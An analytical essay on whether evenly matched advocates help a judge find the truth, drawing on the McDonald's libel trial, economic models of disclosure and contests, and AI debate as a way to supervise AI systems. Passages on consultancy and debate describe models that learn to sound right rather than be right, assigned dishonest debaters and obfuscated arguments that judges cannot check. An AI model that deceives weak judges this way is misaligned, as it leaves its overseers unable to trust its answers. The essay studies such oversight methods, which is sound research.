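# Whether evenly matched AI advocates lead a judge to the truth or mainly raise the cost of the contest

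## Advocates, judges and what an even match means

In an adversarial process, two advocates argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. Common-law trials work this way. So does AI debate, which researchers proposed in 2018 as a method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Both processes rely on advocates of roughly equal strength. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether that equality makes the judge's decisions more accurate or mainly makes the contest more expensive.

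A libel case illustrates an uneven match between advocates. In 1990 McDonald's sued Helen Steel and David Morris, who belonged to a small London campaign group, over a six-page leaflet. The leaflet accused the company of destroying rainforest, treating animals cruelly and exploiting children through advertising, among other things. English law required the defendants to prove that the leaflet was true. The European Court of Human Rights described the trial in *Steel and Morris v UK* (2005). It lasted 313 court days, the longest in English legal history, with 130 witnesses and some 40,000 pages of documents. McDonald's had barristers experienced in defamation and spent, by the British government's account, more than £10 million. Steel and Morris could not get legal aid. They had about £40,000 in donations and occasional help from unpaid lawyers, but they represented themselves at every hearing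 on the truth of the leaflet. The judge, sitting without a jury, found the claims about rainforest false, but found that the company did exploit children in its advertising and was responsible for cruelty to some of the animals.

Suppose instead that two copies of the same AI model argue one of those claims, the one about advertising to children, before a judge who has not read the file. Both copies receive the whole file. One must argue that the claim is true and the other that it is false. Each writes a short opening statement, and then they answer each other in turn, quoting from the advertisements and the testimony. After perhaps two thousand words the judge chooses between them, and the chosen copy scores a win and the other a loss. Neither side has the better lawyer, and neither runs out of money first. That does not settle whether this judge is more likely to be right than Mr Justice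 Bell, who spent six months on a 762-page judgment.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

The McDonald's trial followed an adversarial procedure, in which the parties gather and present the evidence and the judge mostly listens. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge leads the search for evidence. A German criminal court, for example, must take evidence on its own initiative on every fact that bears on its decision, although the prosecution and defence may ask it to hear more.

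Few real courts are purely one or the other. *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (Parisi, 2000) treats the two procedures as the ends of a continuous scale, and the McDonald's case shows why that is sensible. According to the British government, the trial judge reworded the defendants' questions to witnesses for them, and the Court of Appeal did its own research to supplement their submissions. When competition between the parties breaks down, some lawyers want this kind of active judge. Others, as the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System* notes, would keep the judge's role as it is and replace ineffective advocates with more capable ones.

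### AI debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for supervising an AI system whose answers are too hard for a person to check. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. The agents learn by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself and adjusts to the verdicts.

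Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, rather than compare every merit of the two places. The proposal depends on a claim they present as empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where the claim holds, an agent's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth.

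In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage over legal argument, because nobody is rewarded for defending a falsehood. Experimenters have mostly removed this choice. In their own first experiment, Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. This makes AI debate much more like a trial than its inventors intended, because one debater has to defend a wrong answer, like a barrister with a bad case.

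The usual comparison for debate is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word allowance so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model may learn only to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in everyday use, whenever someone must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

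*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also compares debate with direct question-answering, in which the judge decides without help. Consultancy removes the opponent, whereas an uneven debate keeps a weak one. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore measures the value of having an opponent, but not how much it matters that the opponent is evenly matched.

### Three kinds of equality

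Irving and colleagues did think that it matters. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, they wrote, she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. Self-play looks like an easy remedy, since both debaters then run on the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. But "equally capable" can refer to at least three things:

- **Skill** is how good an advocate is at finding arguments and putting them to the judge.
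- **Cost of argument** is what an advocate must give up, in money, time or computation, to produce one more page of it.
- **Information** is what an advocate can see.

Advocates can be equally skilled but have unequal access to information or computation. Two copies of one model debating a question about a novel have identical skill, but if one has the novel and the other has only a summary, the second cannot show that a scene its opponent describes was invented. If both have the novel but one runs on hardware that is ten times cheaper, that copy can write ten drafts of each reply and submit the best, while the other can write only one draft for the same money.

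Steel and Morris were behind on all three counts. They lacked skill in procedure, and withdrew six of their seven grounds in an interim appeal because they wrongly believed they could raise them again later. They also struggled with the cost. A daily transcript of the trial cost about £750, or £375 if the two sides split it, and Steel earned around £65 a week when she had work. McDonald's also had information that they lacked. It had sent private investigators to the group's meetings and told the defendants that no notes of those visits existed. During the trial it emerged that there were notes, and the judge ordered the company to hand over part of them.

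Even identical advocates may be in unequal positions. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the false side took more work to argue. Both debaters had the full story, yet the dishonest one often took longer to write a speech. The experimenters held back each speech until both were ready, so that the delay would not reveal who was lying. Speaking order can also favour one side. Irving and colleagues suggested several fixes, including simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, and bonus points like those the second player receives in Go.

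The gap between the advocates and the judge is separate from the match between the advocates, and every experiment on debate has to create it. Michael and colleagues created a gap in information by letting the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) created a gap in ability. They used one strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters, and laypeople or less capable models as judges. In both designs, the two debaters had the same access to the material, whatever their advantage over the judge.

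### Match and level

The match between two advocates is how equal they are in skill, and their level is how skilled they both are. Two first-year law students are evenly matched, and so are two leading barristers, but the judge hears very different arguments from the two pairs.

In court, how evenly matched the advocates are and how skilled they are tend to change together. A libel barrister for Steel and Morris would have narrowed the gap between the sides and also improved the quality of argument, and nobody could have said afterwards which had changed the result. AI debate makes these effects easier to separate. In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself, so the two sides stay equally skilled as training improves them. Experimenters can also create an uneven match by pairing a strong model with a weak one.

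Under the principle of "equality of arms", which the European Court of Human Rights applied in the McDonald's case, each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against the other. The state need not make the two sides totally equal. The court held that Steel and Morris had not had that opportunity and that the trial had been unfair, but it did not hold that Mr Justice Bell had got the facts about rainforest or advertising wrong. A court can find a trial unfair without finding that the judge got the facts wrong, which is one reason to be careful with the idea that a fair contest leads to the truth.

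### What "converging on truth" can mean

People who say that matched advocates converge on the truth may mean that the judge is right more often. This is a claim about accuracy, the share of decisions that match the true answer, and it needs a comparison with a judge who hears unequal advocates, one advocate or no advocate.

They may mean instead that the result follows the merits and not the money. In economic models of contests, the merits (F) are the probability that a side wins when neither side has an advantage in argument. Matching the advocates can remove the influence of money without making the judge more accurate. In an invented example, the side in the right has the richer advocate in 50 of 100 disputes. It wins 45 of those and 25 of the other 50, so the judge is right 70 times. If the advocates are then matched and the side in the right wins 70% of the time, whichever side that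 is (F = 0.7), money no longer affects the outcome, but the judge is still wrong in 30 disputes. A reformer who cares about fairness might welcome that change, though it would offer nothing to one who cares only about accuracy.

The strongest reading is that the judge's errors vanish as evenly matched advocates both improve. If better pairs of advocates raised the judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% but no further, this claim would still be false. Irving and colleagues made a similar claim when they conjectured that optimal play in their game yields honest information far beyond the judge's own abilities. They added that no practical system plays optimally and that they had no solid argument about near-optimal play.

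Conjectures of this sort rely on the Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Two advocates are in equilibrium when neither would gain from a different argument or another hour of preparation, given what the opponent is doing.

Truth is not part of that definition, and what an equilibrium looks like depends on what the players are rewarded for. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes debate as a method that works only if training settles into an equilibrium in which both copies of the agent try to help the user. Parisi uses the same concept to predict how much two litigants spend on a case, in effort, when each wants the highest return from it. Debaters in AI experiments may have no such expense. Michael and colleagues gave the judge a score of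 log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer, with no deduction for length or effort. Such a design can show whether the judge finds the truth, but it cannot show how much two matched advocates would choose to spend if they bore the expense, because its debaters have no reason to economise.

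There are three main positions on the value of an even match. The first is that matched opponents reveal the truth, a view supported by formal models of disclosure. The second is that they mostly cancel each other out and spend more in doing so. Economists express this view with contest success functions, formulas that turn both sides' efforts and the merits into a probability of winning. The third is that the judge and the question matter more than the match.

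## The case that matched opponents bring out the truth

A judge who investigates alone needs a working theory of the case to know which witnesses to call and which documents to read. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued that the judge tends to accept this theory as the conclusion before looking properly at the evidence against it. Two opposed advocates guard against this because each keeps arguing for one reading of the case until all the evidence has been presented. If one of them is incompetent, the judge hears only one reading argued well and may settle on it as early as a judge working alone would.

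Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defined adjudication by how the parties take part in it. They are guaranteed a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and the decision must withstand reasoned criticism. Elections don't have to meet that standard. Fuller noted that a judge, unlike a voter watching a campaign broadcast, may not sleep through the arguments.

Other lawyers have put more weight on gathering facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) quotes the legal theorist Monroe Freedman, who held that the best way to find the truth is to make "a skilled advocate for each side" responsible for investigating and presenting the facts. Each advocate looks for facts the other would rather not find, so together they are likely to find everything that matters. Freedman's wording covers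 both how evenly the sides are matched and how skilled they are, since each side has an advocate and both advocates are skilled.

### Evidence that advocates can hide but not forge

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) modelled this argument mathematically in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their model, advocates can withhold evidence, such as a laboratory report, but cannot forge it. How much the judge learns then depends on how the judge interprets missing evidence.

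A sophisticated judge knows what kind of evidence an advocate holds and what the advocate wants. Suppose a company has tested its product's safety and received a score from 0 to 10, with every whole number equally likely, and wants the judge to believe the score was high. If the judge took silence to mean an average score of 5, a company with anything above 5 would do better to show its result. Silence would then come only from companies with scores of 0 to 5, which average 2.5, so those with 3, 4 or 5 would show their results too. By the same reasoning, companies with a 2 would show theirs, and then those with a 1, until the judge could conclude that a silent company had scored 0. Because the judge can learn the score from one self-interested party, Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between advocates may be unnecessary in cases like this.

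A naive judge decides only on the evidence presented and infers nothing from what the advocates leave out. One advocate can easily mislead such a judge by showing only the favourable evidence. Adding a second advocate does not always help, because both may want to hide the same thing. Two heater manufacturers, for instance, may both prefer not to mention a defect that their products share.

The result changes if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a judge who had seen all the evidence would award a claimant £60,000. If the judge is about to award £40,000, the claimant gains by producing the rest of the evidence, and if the judge is about to award £80,000, the defendant does. Some party always wants to correct a wrong award and is able to, so no wrong award can be an equilibrium. The judge only has to decide correctly once all the evidence has been produced, and does not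 have to be suspicious or know in advance what evidence exists.

This is the strongest formal support for the view that opposed advocates lead a judge to the truth, and it applies to the judges who most need help. It requires each advocate to be able to produce the missing evidence when the judge is about to err against them, but once both can do that, it makes no difference if one is the better lawyer. An uneven match does harm here when it leaves one side unable to produce that evidence. If the claimant cannot find the missing documents, for example, the defendant will still correct awards that are too high, but nobody will correct awards that are too low.

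### Paying people to look

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already have the evidence. In many disputes someone has to search for it, which takes effort that the judge cannot see. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, compared hiring one unbiased investigator with hiring two advocates with opposed interests, when pay can depend only on the final decision. They found that the two advocates either produce more information or cost less.

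A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose looking for evidence on either side costs £100 and succeeds half the time. The judge decides for a side if there is evidence only for that side, and leaves things as they are if there is evidence for both sides or neither.

Suppose first that a single investigator earns a bonus whenever the judge changes the status quo. The investigator has a 50% chance of the bonus whether they search on one side or both, because finding evidence for both sides leaves the status quo in place. The second search costs £100 and adds nothing to the investigator's expected pay, however large the bonus. A bonus for keeping the status quo would not help either, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

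Now suppose that one advocate earns a bonus if side A wins and another earns one if side B wins. An advocate who doesn't search earns nothing. Searching gives an advocate a 25% chance of winning, which happens when the search succeeds and the opponent's fails. So any bonus above £400 makes searching worthwhile for both, and the judge gets the results of both searches.

If each search succeeds only a quarter of the time, a single investigator will do both only for a bonus of at least £800, which means an average payment of at least £300 for £200 of work. Two advocates would do the same searches for an average of £200 between them. *Advocates* relies on the assumption that pay depends on the decision, but *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the same line of research, allows contracts that reward the information itself and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

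Matched search costs matter here. If a search costs B's advocate £500 and the bonus is £400, that advocate will not search. A then wins whenever A's search succeeds, including the half of those cases in which B's advocate would have found an answer had it searched.

Real people respond to these incentives less neatly. Lind and colleagues asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a criminal case about a tavern stabbing, in which the only issue was self-defence. The students used points to buy facts, at a price that rose with each purchase, then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The experimenters told some students to advance a client's interests, and tied their pay partly to the verdict. They told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of favourable facts that each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

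The partisans searched harder only when the evidence was against them. When 25% of the facts were in their favour, partisans who believed their opponent was also a partisan bought 27.5 facts on average, compared with 21.5 for students with neutral instructions facing such an opponent. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. The partisans also reported almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral students reported favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly the same proportions as they had found them.

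A rough calculation from these averages shows how this can distort what the judge sees. A partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable. A partisan with the stronger case bought only 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each passed on only the favourable facts, the judge would see a split of roughly 35% to 65%, although the true split was 25% to 75%. Dewatripont and Tirole would want the losing side to make this extra effort, but it would give a judge who simply counts facts a less accurate picture.

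### Six facts and a judge who counts

Suppose there are six facts about a dispute, four for side A and two for side B, and A is in the right. Each advocate looks for the facts that help their own side and shows the judge every one they find. The judge counts the facts and decides for the side with more.

If both advocates find 90% of their own facts, the judge sees an average of 3.6 facts for A and 1.8 for B. If A's advocate finds only 40% while B's still finds 90%, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and the wrong side leads. If both find only 30%, the averages are 1.2 and 0.6. The ratio is right again, but with so few facts found, chance often puts the wrong side ahead or produces a tie. The table shows how often each outcome occurs if every fact is found or missed independently, and includes two more pairs of advocates.

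| Share of own facts found (A, B) | Average facts shown (A, B) | A leads | Tie | B leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 3.6, 1.8 | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
| 40%, 90% | 1.6, 1.8 | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| 90%, 40% | 3.6, 0.8 | 99% | 1% | under 1% |
| 40%, 40% | 1.6, 0.8 | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| 30%, 30% | 1.2, 0.6 | 53% | 31% | 16% |

When the stronger advocate happens to be on the right side, the judge is slightly more accurate than with two strong advocates. But nobody knows beforehand which side is right. Suppose each side is equally likely to have the stronger advocate and the judge settles ties by tossing a coin. With one advocate at 90% and the other at 40%, the judge is right about 71% of the time. Weakening the stronger advocate to 40% raises this only to 73%, while strengthening the weaker one to 90% raises it to 98%. In this example, nearly all the benefit of an even match comes from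 strengthening the weaker side rather than from equality itself.

A judge who knew that A's advocate finds 40% of the facts and B's finds 90% could correct for the mismatch by dividing the number of facts each advocate finds by that advocate's rate. On average, this gives the true counts of four for A and two for B. But a judge who needs advocates may not be able to tell how good each one is.

### Opponents who can always ask for another test

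In the models so far, the advocates know the truth or search for fixed pieces of evidence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) lets them choose what to investigate. Nobody knows the truth at the start. Each advocate designs an investigation, and the judge sees the results. Investigating costs nothing.

In their example of a criminal trial, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Out of 100 defendants, a prosecutor acting alone would choose an investigation that points to all 30 who are guilty and to 30 who are innocent. Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all. A defence attorney acting alone would gather no information, and the judge would acquit everyone. In both cases, the judge is right about 70 of the 100 defendants.

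When both attorneys take part, neither strategy works. The judge would convict all 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's investigation points to, so the defence gains from any further test that clears some of them. If the judge would instead acquit a group of defendants despite some doubt, the prosecutor gains from a test that might incriminate some of them. At least one attorney has a reason to ask for another test until the judge is certain, so the judge learns the truth about all 100 defendants.

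This result holds because an advocate can add to what the judge knows but cannot take away what the other advocate has shown. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that adding advocates, or setting their interests further apart, never gives the judge less information, as long as the outcomes can be ranked by how informative they are. Some outcomes cannot be ranked, because one is more informative about one aspect of the question and less informative about another. In those cases, they note, more competition can leave the judge worse off.

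### From evidence to argument

In a trial, the judge can inspect exhibits, but in AI debate much of what the judge reads is argument, and a debater can assert anything. Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the opponent can protect the judge from false claims, as verifiable evidence does in models of disclosure.

The argument for this premise is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an opponent needs to find only one question that exposes it. Suppose a debater falsely states that nothing in 40,000 pages of trial documents mentions a certain supplier. The opponent only has to quote one page that does, and the judge can check the claim by reading that page. The liar can respond with a second lie, for example that the page refers to a different company, but this claim is narrower and easier to check. If the exchange continues this way, it reaches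 a claim that even a weak judge can settle.

Some people defend debate by saying that lies are easier to refute than to construct. If they are right, the advocates don't have to be as evenly matched. For example, if a convincing lie takes ten hours to construct and two hours to refute, an honest advocate can keep up with a fifth of the liar's resources. The greater this advantage, the less an even match matters. If refuting a lie takes as long as constructing it, the honest advocate needs as many resources as the liar.

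Some falsehoods, unlike the one about the supplier, cannot be disproved by quoting a single page. "The campaign as a whole did not exploit children" is an example. The premise that lies are easier to refute would fail entirely for an obfuscated argument, which is false but has so many steps that even an equally capable opponent cannot find the flaw. How often the premise holds is an empirical question, and the answer may change as both debaters improve.

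### Access to the same evidence

In the first version of their model, Gentzkow and Kamenica let every advocate run any investigation. They dropped this assumption in a 2016 revision and found that the effect of competition on disclosure is ambiguous in general.

In one example, two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given consumer. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can either reveal how well its drug works for each consumer or reveal nothing.

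If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both reveal everything, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious consumers now buy. But a company that reveals while its rival stays silent sells to only 20%, and the rival sells to 40%. So each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. If the two companies had colluded, they would have revealed everything.

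These two companies are perfectly matched in skill, cost and the amount of information they control, but competition between them still suppresses the truth because neither has access to the other's information. If each company could also publish results about its rival's drug, it would want to do so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce disclosure, whatever the advocates' preferences, if and only if any single advocate can supply as much information as all of them could together.

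Equal information here means overlapping information. Two advocates who have each read a different half of a file are equally well informed, but neither can expose what the other leaves out. Steel and Morris had this problem with the notes of McDonald's private investigators. Two copies of a model that both receive the whole file would meet this condition, at least for anything in the file.

Opposed advocates can also help a judge when they draw on separate sources. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a result by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which two opposed advocates each make an independent observation and report on it with verifiable evidence. The judge always learns more from their reports than from making one such observation directly. But the advocates have two observations and the judge working alone has one, so part of the advantage comes from the extra evidence and would exist without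 any rivalry.

### Interests that are not fully opposed

The arguments above also rely on one side wanting to reveal whatever the other side wants to hide, but opposed advocates may share some interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica change their trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the only doubt is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or through torture. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence wants an acquittal, but neither wants to help terrorist organisations learn how the CIA works.

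In the model, c measures how much both attorneys care about this shared interest. When c is below 4, their rivalry outweighs it and the judge learns the truth. When c is 16, they may stop revealing information once the judge is 75% sure one way or the other. When c is above 25, neither attorney wants to reveal anything. Even if the attorneys are perfectly matched, the judge learns less as their shared interest grows.

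Even completely opposed advocates may disclose nothing, depending on how they are rewarded. Suppose each advocate's reward is the probability that the judge finally assigns to their side. If neither advocate knows the truth in advance, a further test helps and hurts each side equally on average, so neither expects to gain from it. Any amount of disclosure is then an equilibrium, including none. Opposed advocates have a reason to keep testing when the reward jumps at a threshold, as it does when a judge must either convict or acquit. How much AI debaters disclose could therefore depend on whether they are rewarded for winning or for moving the judge's probability.

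Having advocates speak in turn can help or hurt. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when interests overlap, an advocate may hold back a useful fact because it would prompt the next speaker to reveal something worse. But *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that when agents with opposed interests speak publicly, one after the other, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone does as well as they would if the decision maker knew the truth. It also finds that this is the only simple arrangement that both guarantees such an equilibrium and resists collusion. The result does not rule out other, worse equilibria under the same arrangement.

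Some questions do not divide into two opposed sides. Fuller called them polycentric. His example was a collection of paintings that a Mrs Timken left to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the choice about each painting affects the choices about all the others. Neither museum has a single issue on which it could present its proofs. Fuller thought that nearly all disputes are polycentric to some degree, and that this rules out adjudication only when the polycentric element dominates. Unlike a claim that an advertisement targeted children, the best way to divide a research budget among thirty projects is not easy to argue for and against.

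### Forged evidence and the cost of a hearing

Two premises remain, that the judge can verify the evidence and that producing it is cheap. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, drop both. In their model a claimant and a defendant know the true amount of damages, x, and the judge knows only the average for cases of this kind, μ. Either party may testify that the amount is some other figure, xᵢ, at a cost of

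γ + ½(xᵢ − x)²

Here γ is the fixed cost of appearing in court. The second term is the cost of falsification, which rises faster and faster as the testimony moves away from the truth. For example, an expert witness may charge more for a bigger distortion. The claimant wants a high award, the defendant wants a low one, and the judge wants an accurate one.

Suppose the average damages are £10,000 and appearing at a hearing costs a party £2,000. If the true damages are £11,000, the claimant would have to spend £2,000 to gain £1,000, so neither party testifies and the judge awards the average. The same happens whenever the true amount is between £8,000 and £12,000. If the true damages are £15,000, the claimant testifies to about £15,980. The judge expects an exaggeration of this size, subtracts it and awards exactly £15,000. The defendant stays silent because paying to appear would bring no gain.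 In this equilibrium the parties never both testify, which is very different from Fuller's picture of a judge held between two readings of the case.

The two costs undermine different results. The fixed cost of appearing leads to wrong awards. The judge can no longer infer the worst from a party's silence, since a silent party may simply have had too little at stake. Nor can the judge rely on somebody to correct every mistake, because small mistakes are not worth correcting. The falsification cost does not by itself prevent a sophisticated judge from finding the truth, but it makes the parties waste money on exaggerations that the judge then removes. It also undermines the protection that Milgrom and Roberts found for the naive judge, who would take the figure of £15,980 at face value. The defendant could respond only with an exaggeration in the other direction or with a true figure that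 looks no more reliable than the false one.

Hearing both sides still has some value here. If the judge summons only the claimant, the claimant exaggerates by £1,000. If the judge summons both, the claimant adds £500 and the defendant subtracts £500, because each testimony now carries only half the weight. The average of the two is the true amount. (Whether a judge should summon the parties or leave the choice to them is a separate matter.)

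Producing evidence can also be too easy. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the judge can read everything without effort, so no advocate can bury the other's evidence under useless material. But an advocate can do this when the judge has limited time. If adding another thousand pages takes almost no work, the side with the weaker case has a reason to add them, and an equally capable opponent can respond with a thousand more.

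Emons and Fluet assume that falsification costs both parties the same, and a small change to their model shows how this equality can keep the award correct. Suppose a naive judge summons both parties and always awards the average of their two figures. With equal costs, each party exaggerates by £500 in its own favour, the exaggerations cancel out, and the award is correct. If falsification becomes half as expensive for the claimant alone, the claimant exaggerates by £1,000 and the award is £250 too high. If it becomes half as expensive for both, each exaggerates by £1,000 and the award is correct again, but together they spend £500 on falsification, twice as much as before.

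## The case that matched opponents mostly cancel out and spend more

Gordon Tullock, an American economist trained as a lawyer, argued in *Trials on Trial* (1980) and *The Case against the Common Law* (1997) that much of what opposing advocates do in court cancels out. He reasoned that one side tries to bring out the truth and the other tries to obscure it, so two equally good advocates mostly undo each other's work, and both have to be paid. The collection *Law and Economics* (Tullock, 2005) includes chapters from the first book and all of the second.

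Zywicki, in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, quotes Tullock's arithmetic for this view. If each side in an American case provides 45% of the resources and the government provides the other 10%, then 55% go towards the correct result and 45% towards an incorrect one. Tullock thought the share going towards an incorrect result might be only 5% if a judge did most of the investigating. He made these percentages up, and admitted that his belief in the greater accuracy of European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics.

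This arithmetic counts what each side spends but not what the spending achieves. If a dollar buys more persuasion for a true case than for a false one, equal spending does not cancel out. Irving and colleagues assume something like this when they say lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Tullock's point about incentives is harder to dismiss. Anything that raises one litigant's chance of winning lowers the opponent's by the same amount. Litigants also impose costs they don't pay. For example, a plaintiff can question a company's senior officials for hours before trial without compensating the company for their time. Tullock compared the result to an arms race. He expected the total cost, including courts, witnesses and jurors, to come close to the amount in dispute.

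### A contest without merits

Tullock also turned the idea into a formula. He meant it for a setting with "much resemblance to a court trial", a phrase that Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, quote from his 1980 paper. If side A spends x and side B spends y, A wins with probability

p = x / (x + y)

Suppose the stake is $1 million and two sides, A and B, each spend $100,000, so each has an even chance of winning. If A spends another $100,000, its chance rises to two thirds, which adds about $167,000 to its expected winnings. B can reason the same way. They stop at $250,000 each, where another dollar spent adds only a dollar of expected winnings. Parisi, Luppi and Guerra (2017), in *Gordon Tullock and the Virginia School of Law and Economics*, give the general result that each litigant spends a quarter of the stake.

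"Rent dissipation" is economists' term for the contestants' combined spending as a share of the prize. Here it is 50%. If the two sides had agreed to spend $1,000 each, they would have had the same chances and saved $498,000 between them. The share rises towards 100% with more contestants. For two litigants, though, Tullock's formula predicts only half the loss he expected from real trials, before adding the cost of the courts.

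The formula has no term for who is right, so two matched advocates each win half the time. Tullock sometimes called American trials a lottery, but this version of his model cannot be used to test that charge because the charge is already built into it. The model has still been useful outside the courtroom. Corchón's *The theory of contests*, for example, applies it to political parties that compete through advertising.

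### Adding the merits

In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001), success in a lawsuit depends on both the true degree of fault and the effort on each side. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, restate the formula, which for side A is

p = F·x^α / (F·x^α + (1−F)·y^α)

Here x and y are the amounts of argument the two sides produce, F stands for the merits, and the exponent α measures how decisive argument is. If α is 0, argument has no effect and A wins with probability F. If α is 1, a side that doubles its argument doubles its odds of winning. If F is 0.7, A starts with odds of 7 to 3.

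Suppose the stake V is the same for both sides and a unit of argument costs each of them c. One more unit raises A's chance of winning by αp(1−p)/x. It is worth buying as long as this gain, multiplied by V, exceeds c. A therefore stops where

c·x = α·p(1−p)·V

The same calculation for B gives c·y = α·p(1−p)·V. The right-hand side is the same as A's, so x = y. The two amounts of argument then cancel, leaving p = F, and each side spends α·F(1−F)·V. With F = 0.7, α = 1 and a stake of $1 million, A wins 70% of the time and each side spends $210,000, or $420,000 in all.

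The decisiveness of argument, α, changes how much the two sides spend but not how often each wins. They spend $210,000 between them if α is 0.5 and $420,000 if it is 1, but A wins 70% of the time in both cases. If training makes both advocates more persuasive, so that α rises, each must spend more to avoid falling behind, and the judge becomes no more accurate.

Cheaper argument does not save money either. If c falls by half for both sides, each produces twice as much argument for the same $210,000. The judge has twice as much to read, and A still wins 70% of the time. This is one theoretical basis for the claim that AI will start an arms race in law, although in this model only the amount of argument grows, not the spending.

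If extra effort carries no penalty, neither side has a reason to stop arguing. Many AI debaters face no penalty, because their scores do not fall when they work harder. A word limit then determines how much each one writes. If both debaters use their full allowance, x = y again, so the formula still gives p = F.

These results hold only if each side expects to do better by arguing than by giving up, which at F = 0.7 requires α to be no higher than about 1.43. Above that, B would spend more than its chance of winning is worth. As α grows without limit, the merits drop out of the formula and whichever side produces more argument wins.

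Hirshleifer and Osborne evaluate outcomes by two criteria, the total cost of litigation and justice, which they define as the plaintiff's success equaling the defendant's degree of fault. Evenly matched opponents with equal stakes meet the second criterion exactly. This works well when the court divides damages, because a driver who was 70% at fault pays 70% of them. On a yes-or-no question, a 70% success rate means the judge is wrong in three cases out of ten.

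### When one side argues more cheaply

Let k be the opponent's unit cost divided by one's own. If B can produce argument at half of A's cost, then k is 0.5 for A. The two equations for spending still have the same right-hand side, so both sides spend the same amount of money, but B gets twice as much argument for it. A's odds of winning become

F/(1−F) × k^α

The table gives the results for F = 0.7, α = 1 and a stake of $1 million.

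| Opponent's unit cost | A's chance of winning | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Four times A's | 90% | $175,000 |
| Twice A's | 82% | $291,000 |
| Equal to A's | 70% | $420,000 |
| Half of A's | 54% | $497,000 |
| A quarter of A's | 37% | $465,000 |

If A's opponent has a fourfold cost advantage, A usually loses despite having the better case. An even match is clearly better here, because removing the advantage brings A's chance of winning from 37% back to 70% and slightly reduces total spending, from $465,000 to $420,000.

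When the merits are even (F = 0.5), however, a side with a fourfold cost advantage wins 80% of the time, and the two sides spend $320,000 in total. Equalizing their costs raises the total to $500,000. Spending rises with p(1−p), where p is one side's chance of winning, and this is highest when both sides have equal chances. Matching the opponents therefore raises spending whenever it makes the result less certain.

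A court or a designer of AI debates usually does not know which side has the better case. Suppose A is in the right, F = 0.7, and either side is equally likely to have the fourfold advantage. Averaged over the first and last rows of the table, the judge is right about 64% of the time and the parties spend $320,000. Matching the parties raises accuracy to 70% and spending to $420,000. That is about $1.6 million of extra spending for each additional correct decision, in disputes worth $1 million. The extra spending may be worthwhile if correct decisions also benefit people outside the dispute, for instance by deterring others from breaking the law.

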